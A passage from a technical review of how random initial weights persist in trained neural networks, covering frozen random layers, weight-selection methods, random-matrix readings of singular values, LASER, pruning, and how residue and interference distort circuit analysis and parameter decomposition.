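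The opposite arrangement keeps the embeddings random and trains all the layers above them. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) gave each token a fixed pattern of random black and white pixels as its embedding. Training still converged, but took 5 to 10 times as long. The fixed vectors identify the tokens, and the later layers learn how to process each one.

Even a transformer with no trained weights can compute a useful function if the prompt supplies the necessary information. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a prompt can make a transformer with random attention, embedding and output weights reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This standard statistical method predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving more weight to those similar to the new input. Attention suits this task because it also computes a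 weighted average. The result concerns what such a network can represent, and doesn't imply that ordinary prompts would make a random language model useful.

### Training only the normalization parameters

Image classifiers can work with even fewer trained parameters. Batch normalization rescales each channel, then multiplies it by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only γ and β in a family of residual networks and froze everything else, including the output layer.

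A 110-layer network with only 8,300 trained parameters, 0.48% of its 1.7 million, and the rest left random reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% when all of them were trainable. Accuracy rose with the number of random features, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. Making the 14-layer network 32 times as wide raised its accuracy to 73%.

The position of the trained parameters mattered more than their number. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of γ and β, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 percentage points lower. Changing γ strengthens, weakens or reverses a whole random feature, whereas changing one weight alters the feature only slightly.

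ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was much harder. With only γ and β trained, the correct class was among a 200-layer network's five best guesses for 32% of images. Training the output layer as well raised this to 57%, but training the output layer alone gave only 2.7%. As in Zhong and Andreas's experiments, training only the output layer was not enough for a deep random network. Training also had to adjust the activations between the random layers.

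Frankle and colleagues point out that one could store such a network as a random seed plus the values of γ and β. The 866-layer network has 14 million parameters, but anyone with the seed could regenerate all but about 65,000 of them. The frozen weights therefore contain no information about the task, even though the network cannot classify images without them.

The same networks also contain random weights that do nothing. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the γ values were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, compared with 4% after ordinary training. Setting these small values to zero did not change the accuracy. Training had effectively switched off those channels, so the weights that feed them no longer matter. Inspecting the frozen weights alone would not reveal which ones the network needs.

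### Selecting weights instead of changing them

Training can also leave every weight at its initial value and choose which ones to keep. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give each random weight a trainable score. On each pass through the network, they use only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%, and treat the rest as zero.

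The score of the weight w from neuron u to neuron v changes at each step by

−η × (derivative of the loss with respect to v's input) × (u's output) × w,

where η is the learning rate. If the connection would push v's input in a direction that lowers the loss, its score rises. This rule also applies to connections outside the current selection, so they can return later.

Ramanujan and colleagues found a subset of the random weights in a 50-layer wide residual network that classified 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly. The subset contained 20.6 million of the network's 69 million weights. ResNet-34, an ordinary trained network with 21.8 million weights, had the same accuracy. Training all the wide network's weights was more effective than selecting from them, with an accuracy of 78.1%.

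The initial distribution affected accuracy here too. The 73.3% came from weights that had the same magnitude within a layer and differed only in sign, while Gaussian weights gave 68.0%.

Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal argument for why good selections exist. Suppose each selection has a tiny probability q of coming close enough to a trained network. If there are S selections, the probability that none of them works is about (1 − q)ˢ, which approaches zero as the network becomes wider and S grows. The argument treats overlapping selections as if they were independent, so it is not a proof.

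The required width need not be enormous, because a few random weights can be summed in many combinations. Suppose an input reaches a neuron through ten parallel connections with random weights between −1 and 1. There are 1,024 ways to choose which connections to keep, and each extra connection would double that number. With ten, the totals spread over a range of about 5, so they are about 0.005 apart on average. Some choice of connections will therefore closely match almost any moderate target weight, so the random weights don't have to change.

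The choice of which weights to keep stores information. There are about 2 to the power of 61 million ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights, so specifying one of them takes up to 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. The search also adjusts one score per weight, so it tunes as many numbers as ordinary training does. If the selection keeps every weight, the network's outputs are random. The finished network's accuracy therefore comes from the selection, although every remaining weight still has its initial value.

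In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) show how much the choice of which random weights to keep can store. They used the same random weights for every layer of a translation model and varied only which ones each layer kept. With fixed pretrained embeddings, the model scored 34.14 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) on a standard test set, 98% of the score of a small trained transformer. Without pretrained embeddings, it scored 29.45. The same random weights can evidently do a different job in each layer.

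These experiments complicate the distinction between learned and leftover weights. In a pruned network, the surviving weights might match the initial checkpoint exactly, so they would appear untouched by training, and only the positions of the zeros would show that the network had learned anything.

### Removing parts of a random layer

If later layers have adapted to a random layer, damaging that layer should make the network perform worse. Staats and colleagues tested this with two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with five weight matrices. The one whose first two layers were frozen at their random initial values reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the fully trained network.

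They then set singular values in the first two layers to zero until they had removed 80% of the sum of each layer's singular values. The fully trained network still reached 50% accuracy, but the network with frozen layers fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

Staats and colleagues matched the amount removed using the sum of the singular values, which matters because the trained layers have some unusually large ones. If they removed the smallest values first, a random 512 × 512 matrix like the second layer would have kept about 49 singular values. The trained matrix would have kept fewer, since its largest values make up more of the sum. The trained network therefore probably lost at least as many directions but kept the important ones. A random matrix has no such small group, so the later layers learn to use signals from all its directions.

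In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues trained a network with four weight matrices in the usual way, then trained it again with its final outputs multiplied by 15, which pushes training towards the lazy regime. The ordinary network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44%. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values from the first three matrices barely affected the ordinary network but significantly lowered the lazy network's accuracy. The ordinary network remained more robust until about 90% of the singular values were gone, when both networks approached chance accuracy.

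The amount removed from the lazy network was small. If its matrices were still close to their random initial values, the smallest fifth of the singular values would account for only about 0.7% of the squared Frobenius norm in the two square matrices and about 10% in the first matrix, which has many more inputs than outputs. Components that are small by this measure can therefore still matter to the layers above.

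Staats and colleagues conclude that layers above a lazily trained matrix can depend strongly on small details of its signal. This is plausible, but the experiments are small and do not isolate it. Removing most of a random matrix also makes its outputs smaller, and the later layers' biases do not shrink to match. Rescaling the remaining signal would show how much of the damage comes from the smaller outputs. Retraining the later layers would show whether the remaining directions still carried enough information to classify the images.

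### Why a fresh random draw is not a substitute

All ten initializations in Zhong and Andreas's experiments gave good results on the algorithmic tasks, so different draws of random weights may be interchangeable before training. Once a model is trained, its random weights can't be swapped for another draw, because training has fitted the embeddings and output layer to those particular weights.

Suppose a frozen layer multiplies a single number x by K random weights r₁, …, r_K, which have mean zero and variance one. The network's task is to output x again. Gradient descent that starts from a readout of zero ends with readout weights proportional to the random weights, so the k-th readout weight is r_k/‖r‖². The output is then

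(r₁² + … + r_K²)x/‖r‖² = x.

Replacing the random weights with a fresh draw r′ while keeping the readout changes the output to (r·r′)x/‖r‖². The dot product of two independent draws is typically about √K in size, while ‖r‖² is about K. With 10,000 hidden neurons, the output shrinks from x to about 0.01x and has the wrong sign half the time. This happens because the readout matches only the old weights, even though the new ones have the same distribution and nearly the same norm.

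The same happens with the nonlinear features of Rahimi and Recht. After a swap, the average output over fresh draws is the sum of the readout weights multiplied by the average feature. For cosine features that approximate the Gaussian kernel, the average feature is a single bump centred on zero, whatever function the readout had learned, and for sine features it is zero everywhere.

In most trained layers, residue supplies only part of the signal, so replacing it would do less harm. Let W₀ be the initial matrix and C the fraction of it that survives. Deleting the residue changes the layer's output for an input x by CW₀x. Replacing it with an equally large fresh draw W₀′ changes the output by C(W₀′ − W₀)x, which is typically √2 times as long, because the swap removes the old contribution and adds an unrelated one. If C is 19%, as in the earlier cosine-schedule example, and the matrix is square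 with the usual initial scale, replacement changes the output by about 27% of the length of x. The effect on the network depends on whether later layers respond to that change.

Staats and colleagues removed singular values but never replaced them with new random numbers, so the claim that fresh noise would be similarly harmful is an inference. Frankle and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zhang, Bengio and Singer, which found that many individual layers of trained image classifiers could be reset to their initial random weights with little loss of accuracy. This doesn't show that new random weights would work as well, because the reset restores the same numbers that the other layers trained alongside.

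## How random weights mislead the reading of singular values

Researchers often sort the components of a trained weight matrix by comparing its singular values with those of a random matrix. They treat the values that fit the random pattern (the bulk) as noise and those outside it (the outliers) as learned. The method is attractive because it needs only the trained matrix, not data or the initial checkpoint.

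### The spectrum of a random matrix

If a large m × n matrix (m ≤ n) has independent random entries with mean zero and variance σ², nearly all its singular values lie between σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m). The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, gives this range and the density of singular values within it. The law holds for Gaussian, uniform and most other distributions of entries, as long as extremely large entries are rare enough.

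For a square matrix with entries of variance 1/n, the range is 0 to 2, and the density at a singular value s is

√(4 − s²)/π.

This curve is highest at zero, so a random square matrix has many small singular values. About a tenth of all its singular values are below 0.16. A matrix four times as wide as it is tall, with the same variance of 1/n, has singular values only between 0.5 and 1.5.

The edges are slightly blurred in a finite matrix. At a width of 4,096, the largest random singular value typically falls within about 0.01 of 2. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) recommends allowing for this variation before calling a value an outlier.

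### When a learned component becomes visible

The standard model of a trained matrix adds one learned component to a random matrix:

W = Z + θuvᵀ,

where Z is square with entries of variance 1/n, u and v are unit vectors, and θ is the strength of the learned component. If θ is greater than 1, one singular value of W separates from the bulk and lies at θ + 1/θ. The squared overlap between its input direction and v is 1 − 1/θ². If θ is 1 or less, no singular value separates, and no singular vector points noticeably towards v.

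| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with v | Learned share of the output for input v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 (edge of the bulk) | About 0 | 45% |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 55% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 96% |

The last column gives the learned component's share of the output's squared length, θ²/(1 + θ²), as in the earlier example with ten learned directions. A component of strength 0.9 supplies almost half of the squared length of the layer's response to v without producing an outlier. Even at strength 2, the random matrix contributes a quarter of the squared length of the outlier's input direction, so interpreting that direction partly means interpreting noise.

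The method is still far more sensitive than inspecting individual weights. At a width of 4,096, a component of strength 2 changes a typical entry by about 0.0005, while a typical random entry is about 0.016. The component would not be visible in any single weight, but its singular value is well above the bulk.

An outlier singular value can also come from a few very large entries in the matrix. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes testing for this by shuffling the entries at random and recomputing the singular values. Shuffling destroys patterns across rows and columns but keeps the sizes of the entries, so an outlier that survives must come from unusually large entries. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* treats such outliers as a sign of overfitting.

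### Evidence for the standard reading

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) tested image classifiers ranging from small fully connected networks to AlexNet and VGG, two large networks trained on ImageNet. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, most singular values of the second weight matrix still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve after training, and a few larger ones lay beyond it.

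They also examined the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, very small gaps are rare. If g is a gap divided by the local average gap, its probability density is close to (πg/2)exp(−πg²/4). The gaps in every trained layer they tested were consistent with this formula. The entries of most singular vectors also looked Gaussian, as they do in a random matrix. In the fully connected layers, the clearest exceptions were the vectors with the largest singular values.

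These tests support the view that most of the spectrum is random, but they don't show where the randomness came from. As Thamm and colleagues explain, the formula for the gaps is universal, meaning it holds for many kinds of random matrix. A matrix full of optimizer noise could pass the tests as easily as one full of initial weights.

Staats and colleagues extended the approach to the language models BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, the query matrices had many outliers, while the attention output matrices stayed close to the random curve. In Pythia, later blocks had more and larger outliers than early ones.

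Staats and colleagues checked whether the outliers reflect the data, using the comparison with principal activation directions described earlier. In a late block of BERT, the overlap (the cosine similarity with the closest such direction) exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum of the matrix that feeds the hidden neurons, and was much lower inside the bulk. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would have a best overlap of about 0.12. Chance can't explain this pattern, so the outliers are very probably learned.

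The overlap does not show how much the network uses those directions, because it ignores how strongly the activations vary along them. A component's typical contribution to the output is its singular value multiplied by the typical size of the input along its direction. If inputs have size 0.01 along one direction and 1 along another, a singular value of 2.5 on the first contributes 0.025, while a singular value of 0.5 on the second contributes 0.5.

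Staats and colleagues therefore also divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten equal groups by size, deleted one group from every matrix of a given type, and measured the rise in perplexity. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity the most in every type of matrix. The attention output matrices were the least sensitive overall.

This experiment supports the standard reading less than it seems to, because the groups of singular values account for very different shares of the squared Frobenius norm. In a random square matrix, the largest tenth of the singular values accounts for 31% of it and the smallest tenth for only 0.08%. Deleting the largest tenth would therefore do more damage even if the network used every direction equally. A fairer comparison would delete the same amount of squared norm from each part of the spectrum.

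### Small singular values that matter

The same experiment produced evidence against the standard reading. In the matrices that lead into and out of Pythia's hidden neurons, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than deleting groups of intermediate ones. The amount of norm removed can't explain this, since the intermediate groups hold more of it.

Staats and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the matrices. A random rectangular matrix has no singular values near zero, so a singular value below the lower edge of the bulk is as much an outlier as one above the upper edge. Training can make a layer respond less to a direction, which lowers the corresponding singular value. In a square matrix the lower edge is already zero, so no singular value can fall below the bulk. In Pythia, the match between small singular values and activation directions emerged late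 in training.

Small singular values seem to matter most after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the model's final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but when they deleted the same tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values and that deleting these could undo a model's alignment.

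A simpler explanation is that the model whose singular values were removed before fine-tuning could adapt to the removal during fine-tuning, while the other model could not. A network that merely relied on random details in its small components could show the same difference. Comparing how much fine-tuning changed the small and large components would distinguish the two explanations.

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) reports what seems to be the opposite result. Its method, LASER, keeps only the largest singular values of a chosen weight matrix. Applying LASER to a single layer of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, raised accuracy on factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1% without further training. The gains came mainly from reducing the feedforward matrices of later layers, while reductions in early layers hurt performance. Sharma and colleagues searched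 over layers and amounts of reduction and kept the setting that helped most.

LASER probably removes some learned information, not only leftover noise. When Sharma and colleagues put only the deleted components back into the model, it answered either with common words such as "the" or with wrong answers of the right kind, such as another language when the question asked for a language. Random weights would be unlikely to favour answers of the right kind.

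Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explain the common words. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B originally gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After LASER, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%. "The" is a good continuation, and the deleted components had learned that it often follows "in".

Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small transformer. They trained it to copy a token from earlier in the text, but in half of the training examples they replaced the correct token with a fixed, meaningless one. The second feedforward layer learned to predict the meaningless token. When they deleted that layer, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 98%.

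LASER therefore removes learned statistics that compete with the answer scored as correct. Ordinary text prediction gets slightly worse, as expected if those statistics were useful. GPT-J's perplexity on its training data rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on which matrix was reduced. Staats and colleagues suggest that LASER may help by removing the effects of alignment training, but GPT-J had no alignment training, so this can't explain its result.

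### Learned structure inside the bulk

The threshold formula implies that training can store information without producing any outliers. For example, a hundred separate components of strength 0.9 would produce no outliers and would add only about 2% to the squared norm of a random matrix of width 4,096.

Thamm and colleagues pushed one of their fully connected networks towards the lazy regime. After training, the second layer's singular values, the gaps between them and the singular vectors all looked random. But replacing the trained layer with its initial version lowered the network's test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that none of the tests detected.

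Subtracting the initial matrix from the trained one revealed structure that the tests had missed. The difference also had a random bulk, but the singular vectors for its largest singular values were clearly non-random. This remedy requires the initial weights, so it loses the method's main advantage.

Thamm and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher" with random weights until its own weights match the teacher's. The student's matrices then look purely random even though every number in them is learned, so no analysis of the spectrum could reveal the learning. The researchers conclude that whether the standard reading works depends on the task. It works well for their image classifiers because the rule those networks learn fits into a few components.

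Training can also change a matrix's singular vectors while barely changing its singular values. *Diffract* reports this in OLMo 2 models that continued training on specialized text such as mathematics. When the researchers restored the old singular values in the retrained matrices and kept the new vectors, the models performed just as well. Comparing only the singular values would therefore miss nearly everything the models learned in this stage.

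### What the fit assumes

The random curve depends on the variance chosen for the matrix entries. Staats and colleagues use the measured variance of each trained matrix because weight decay had shrunk some of Llama's matrices considerably. This makes the shape easier to compare but discards information about scale. If weight decay had shrunk an initial matrix to 19% of its original size and training had done nothing else, the curve would fit perfectly and the comparison would show no change.

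Measured variance also includes the learned components, so strong outliers widen the fitted curve used to identify them. If outliers account for half of a square matrix's squared norm, the edge of the fitted curve lies at 2.83 instead of 2, and a single learned component crosses it only if its strength exceeds 2.4.

A good fit also doesn't show that the randomness is left over from initialization, since optimizer noise can look just as random. A spectrum similar to the initial one is therefore not enough to establish Staats and colleagues' description of attention output matrices as remaining close to their random initial state.

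Underestimating the noise variance can also make ordinary random singular values look like outliers. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) analysed the attention matrices of 11 transformers. They estimated the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. They say this is close to the exact value, but for a square random matrix the estimate is only about a third of the true variance.

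With this estimate in the standard formula for the edge, 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix count as outliers. Dewage and colleagues report that 33% to 39% of the singular values in the square attention matrices are outliers. Most of these outliers probably belong to the bulk.

The shape of the matrix also affects the error. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are smaller. Dewage and colleagues found that the value matrices averaged 1,392 outliers per layer in Llama 2 7B but only 219 in Llama 3 8B, which uses this design. Random matrices of the same shapes would show a drop from about 1,290 to about 140, because the Llama 3 matrices have only 1,024 singular values instead of 4,096, and the same threshold would flag about 13% of the singular values in a random matrix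 of that shape. Dewage and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that learned structure in the value matrices is more spread out.

Their deletion experiments are informative all the same:

- Deleting every outlier from the attention matrices of Mistral 7B lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.
- In Llama 2 7B, deleting as many singular values from below the threshold as there were above it lowered the score from 45.8% to 32.9%.
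- In Llama 3 8B, deleting 7,013 values from below the threshold in the value matrices alone lowered the score from 66.0% to 25.4%.

The first two results come from different models, and the outliers hold most of the matrices' norm, so comparing the two results is weak evidence of which components are learned. The third result is strong evidence that a model can depend on components the method labels as random. Dewage and colleagues accept this, calling the outliers a "dominant" part of what the model learned rather than all of it, and saying that the bulk isn't purely noise. They note that they did not repeat the bulk deletions with different random subsets.

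### Subtracting initial weights that have already gone

Comparing a trained matrix with its initial version avoids some of these problems but can create another. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained small transformers on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 until they generalized, then subtracted each initial matrix from the trained one. On average, 44% to 52% of the difference's singular values were needed to account for 90% of its squared norm, and 77% to 80% were needed for 99%. Xu concludes that learning spread over nearly the full rank of each matrix.

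A purely random square matrix gives almost the same figures, 51% and 77%. A random matrix twice as tall as it is wide, like those in these models' feedforward blocks, gives 66% and 93%. The differences are likely to contain random numbers because weight decay removes the initial weights during training. With a learning rate of 0.001, it had reduced them to less than 0.2% of their original size in the runs whose length Xu gives. When the trained matrix contains almost none of the initial matrix, subtracting the initial matrix adds its random numbers to the result with the opposite sign.

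The same problem affects Xu's test of whether the small components matter. Xu kept only the largest 64 singular values of each difference and added the result to the initial matrix. The discarded part would have cancelled some of the random initial weights, so removing it puts them back in the network. In the smallest model, accuracy fell to 67% with a weight decay of 0.1 and to 3.5% with a weight decay of 1. Stronger decay may have left smaller learned weights, which the restored random weights would disturb more.

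Xu also found that two to six directions of movement in parameter space were enough to keep 95% of the original accuracy. This fits the same explanation, because weight decay shrinks all the initial random weights along one straight line in that space, so a single direction can remove them from every matrix at once. Truncating the trained matrices without subtracting anything would show whether the learned solution needs so many components. In the similar network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the final output matrix lay almost entirely in ten directions.

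### Heavy tails

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argue that a random bulk with a few outliers describes only small or older networks well. In their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, training a modern network creates correlations at every scale, so the spectrum has no clear boundary between noise and signal. The number of large eigenvalues λ (the squared singular values) falls off as a power law, λ⁻ᵅ. They and their collaborators use the exponent α to judge a network's quality from its weights alone.

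Thamm and colleagues question whether the power laws are real. They estimated the exponent separately at different points along the tail, which should give about the same value everywhere if a single power law applies. In most of their networks, the estimate kept changing along the tail. They also ran formal tests on eight layers from four networks and rejected a power law in six. They think the spectra have heavy tails, but that the exponent is a rough summary and not a true property of the matrix.

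Larger language models fit neither account well. *Diffract* follows OLMo 2's attention heads through training. After 20 billion tokens, their spectra had begun to form a power-law tail, as the theory predicts. By 100 billion tokens, the spectra had separate outliers and several narrow peaks that fit neither a power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur curve. The feedforward matrices' spectra stayed closer to a power law, but the fit worsened with further training even as the models improved.

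The exponent was also a poor guide to which parts of a model matter. The researchers ranked attention heads by several spectral measures, including the exponent, then restored the heads one after another to their state before specialized training. Most of these rankings predicted the loss of accuracy about as well as a random order.

### Pruning by the random law

Pruning tests the standard reading, because deleting the bulk should do no harm if the bulk is noise. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) assume that singular values below the edge are mostly random and that the random part of a matrix adds nothing to accuracy. They removed these values during training and maintained or improved accuracy, but only on small image datasets.

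*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with larger networks, is more cautious. It shows how much the fit can differ between layers of one vision transformer. The fit was nearly perfect for one matrix, where 99.73% of the singular values belonged to the fitted bulk, but poor for another, where 73% did.

They compared three ways of choosing which weights to remove, and briefly fine-tuned the network after each round of pruning. Before pruning, the network classified 85.11% of ImageNet images correctly.

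| What the method removes | Accuracy with 50% removed | Accuracy with 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest weights | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Weights chosen by deleting the bulk | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| Weights chosen with a restoration step | 83.27% | 77.94% |

The last method uses the random curve only to decide how much to remove from each layer. It removes too many weights at first and then restores the most useful ones. It works better than deleting the bulk, which suggests that the curve is more reliable for finding layers with spare weights than for finding the spare weights themselves. Berlyand and colleagues themselves say that deleting everything below the edge is too coarse for vision transformers and that some directions below it are not noise.

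The 2026 paper also proves that, under certain conditions, removing a random component barely changes a wide network's outputs. One condition is that the component looks random even given the rest of the network. A random n × n matrix with entries of variance 1/n turns a unit vector into one of length about 1, but each of the n numbers in that vector is tiny. If those numbers act as unrelated noise in a later layer, removing them barely changes that layer's output.

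Training can break this condition by fitting later layers to the particular random weights in earlier layers, as in the networks with frozen random layers. The theorem accounts for this with a constant that measures how strongly later layers respond to small changes, but Berlyand and colleagues have not estimated that constant for modern transformers.

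## How unused weights mislead circuit reading and parameter decomposition

Singular values describe one weight matrix at a time. To work out how parts of a network act together, researchers either multiply matrices from different layers or split all the matrices into simple pieces and look for the pieces that each computation needs. Both approaches start from all the weights, including those that are random or have no effect.

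### Virtual weights between unrelated neurons

Suppose a neuron adds a multiple of the vector q to a transformer's residual stream when it fires, and a neuron in a later layer reads the stream through the weights r. The virtual weight between them is the dot product r·q. Elhage and colleagues use these products to trace circuits from the weights, since a large positive product means the first neuron directly excites the second.

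A large virtual weight may have no effect. The two neurons it connects may belong to computations that never occur in the same text. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A layer in between may also cancel the signal. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so they remove from the stream what they read from it. If the first neuron is dead, it never sends a signal, but multiplying its outgoing weights by later layers' weights still gives a full list of connections.

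Some virtual weights are large by chance. The dot product of two random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional stream typically has a magnitude of about 1/√256, or 0.06. Among 4,096 such products, the largest is usually about 0.22. Every neuron therefore seems to have a few strong connections, even before training.

Initialization residue adds chance products of this kind to a trained network. If q and r are each the sum of a learned part and a random part, then

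r·q = r_learned·q_learned + r_learned·q_random + r_random·q_learned + r_random·q_random.

Only the first term connects two things learned in training. The other three still have an effect whenever both neurons are active, and later layers may have adapted to them, so one can't simply subtract them.

### Folding layer normalization into the weights

In most transformers, layer normalization changes the stream before it reaches the later neuron, so r·q needs a correction. The correction is to fold the gains, offsets and mean subtraction into r and the neuron's bias, as in the test for dead neurons. Folding in the mean subtraction removes from r the one direction that layer normalization always makes inert.

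Leaving out the mean subtraction can make unconnected parts of a network look connected. In a unit vector with 768 entries, a typical entry is about 0.036 in size. If two such vectors each have a mean entry of 0.01, the means add 768 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.077, to their dot product. That is about twice the typical dot product of two unrelated vectors, yet it has no effect on the network. In a model with RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, this contribution does affect the network and must be kept.

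Notes from the Bau Lab treat folding as a reason to mostly ignore layer normalization when building intuition. The division by the standard deviation is still a problem for exact values, because it depends on the input. Neurons in the same layer share this divisor at any given position, so virtual weights from a single source to those neurons can be compared. Comparing virtual weights to different layers is less safe.

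A language model's output has a similar inert direction. Adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between a neuron's virtual weights to the vocabulary affect them.

### A random baseline for composition scores

To find attention heads that work together, Elhage and colleagues compute a composition score,

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖),

where the norms are Frobenius norms. W₁ maps what the earlier head reads to what it writes, and W₂ is one of the matrices through which the later head reads the stream. They then subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes.

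The subtraction matters because even unrelated heads score above zero. If the two matrices are randomly oriented relative to each other, the score is about 1/√D, where D is the width of the stream, or 0.036 for D = 768. Heads that spread their weights evenly over 64 dimensions can score at most 1/√64, or 0.125, which they reach if W₂ reads exactly the dimensions that W₁ writes to. Random heads therefore score more than a quarter of this maximum.

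Even this baseline can mislead if trained heads concentrate their weights in a few directions. If two heads each use 64 directions equally, the score varies by only about 1% by chance. But if each uses a single direction, the score is the absolute cosine similarity between two vectors, and about 5% of unrelated pairs score more than twice the baseline. A fairer comparison would keep each trained head's singular values and randomize only its directions.

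### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

Turner and colleagues tested how much virtual weights can mislead in a model small enough to examine completely. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, so the products of its matrices are exact. They replaced the feedforward block with a transcoder plus a correction for the transcoder's errors. The transcoder is a network that imitates the block using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. They then multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

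One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output is for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text.

To find out which weights matter, Turner and colleagues estimated each weight's effectiveness over about 537 million tokens. For a weight w from a token to the score of a possible next token, effectiveness is

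½w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is 1 if the first token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability the model gives to the next token. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 is about 900 times less effective than a weight of 1.5 towards a token with a probability of 0.2. This is roughly what happens to "utions", whose weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

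Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. If the next token never occurs after the first, removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ))

each time the first token appears. This is negative for every positive w, so the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful throughout the training text.

Some large virtual weights are helpful. For example, the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text lead to pieces of Chinese characters. Others can mislead. A feature that responds to line breaks in code has its largest positive weights from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The weights alone therefore overstate how much the feature depends on position.

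Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. The remaining 15% is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Most of the removed weights had a small but nonzero effect, since only about 5% of all virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero.

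Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described this way, partly because 47.6% of a random sample of weights were helpful on average. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because random weights would also be helpful about half the time. If a token never follows another, a negative weight between them always helps by lowering the probability of a wrong answer. The size of the effects is more informative. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones, whereas random signs would make the two about equal. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit.

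### Why interference resembles residue

Interference weights come from representing many features in few dimensions. Suppose 4,096 features each write to a stream of 256 dimensions, and each should connect only to its own reader, with a weight of 1. The matrix of virtual weights then has a trace of 4,096 and a rank of at most 256. The squared Frobenius norm of any matrix is at least its squared trace divided by its rank, so here it is at least 65,536. The wanted weights contribute only 4,096 of this, so the unwanted ones must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.06, however training arranges the vectors.

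This minimum is almost the same as the typical size of the dot product of two random unit vectors. A table of virtual weights can therefore look equally noisy whether the noise is interference from training or residue from the initial draw. A wider stream reduces interference. Weight decay reduces residue, but it can't remove the interference because 4,096 features still have to share 256 dimensions.

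The pressure is greater in large models. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

Turner and colleagues did not separate interference from residue. They trained without weight decay, so some of the harmful weights they found could be partly residue. They did rescale the weights to a fixed length, which shrinks the initial random values as updates accumulate. Multiplying out the same matrices at initialization would show how much the initial virtual weights have in common with the trained ones.

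### Where a parameter decomposition puts residue

Parameter decomposition splits weight matrices into simpler parts, whereas circuit reading multiplies them together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes each matrix W as a sum of subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns. For each input, a second network estimates every subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that the subcomponent can be partly or fully removed without changing the model's output on that input. Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important on any one input.

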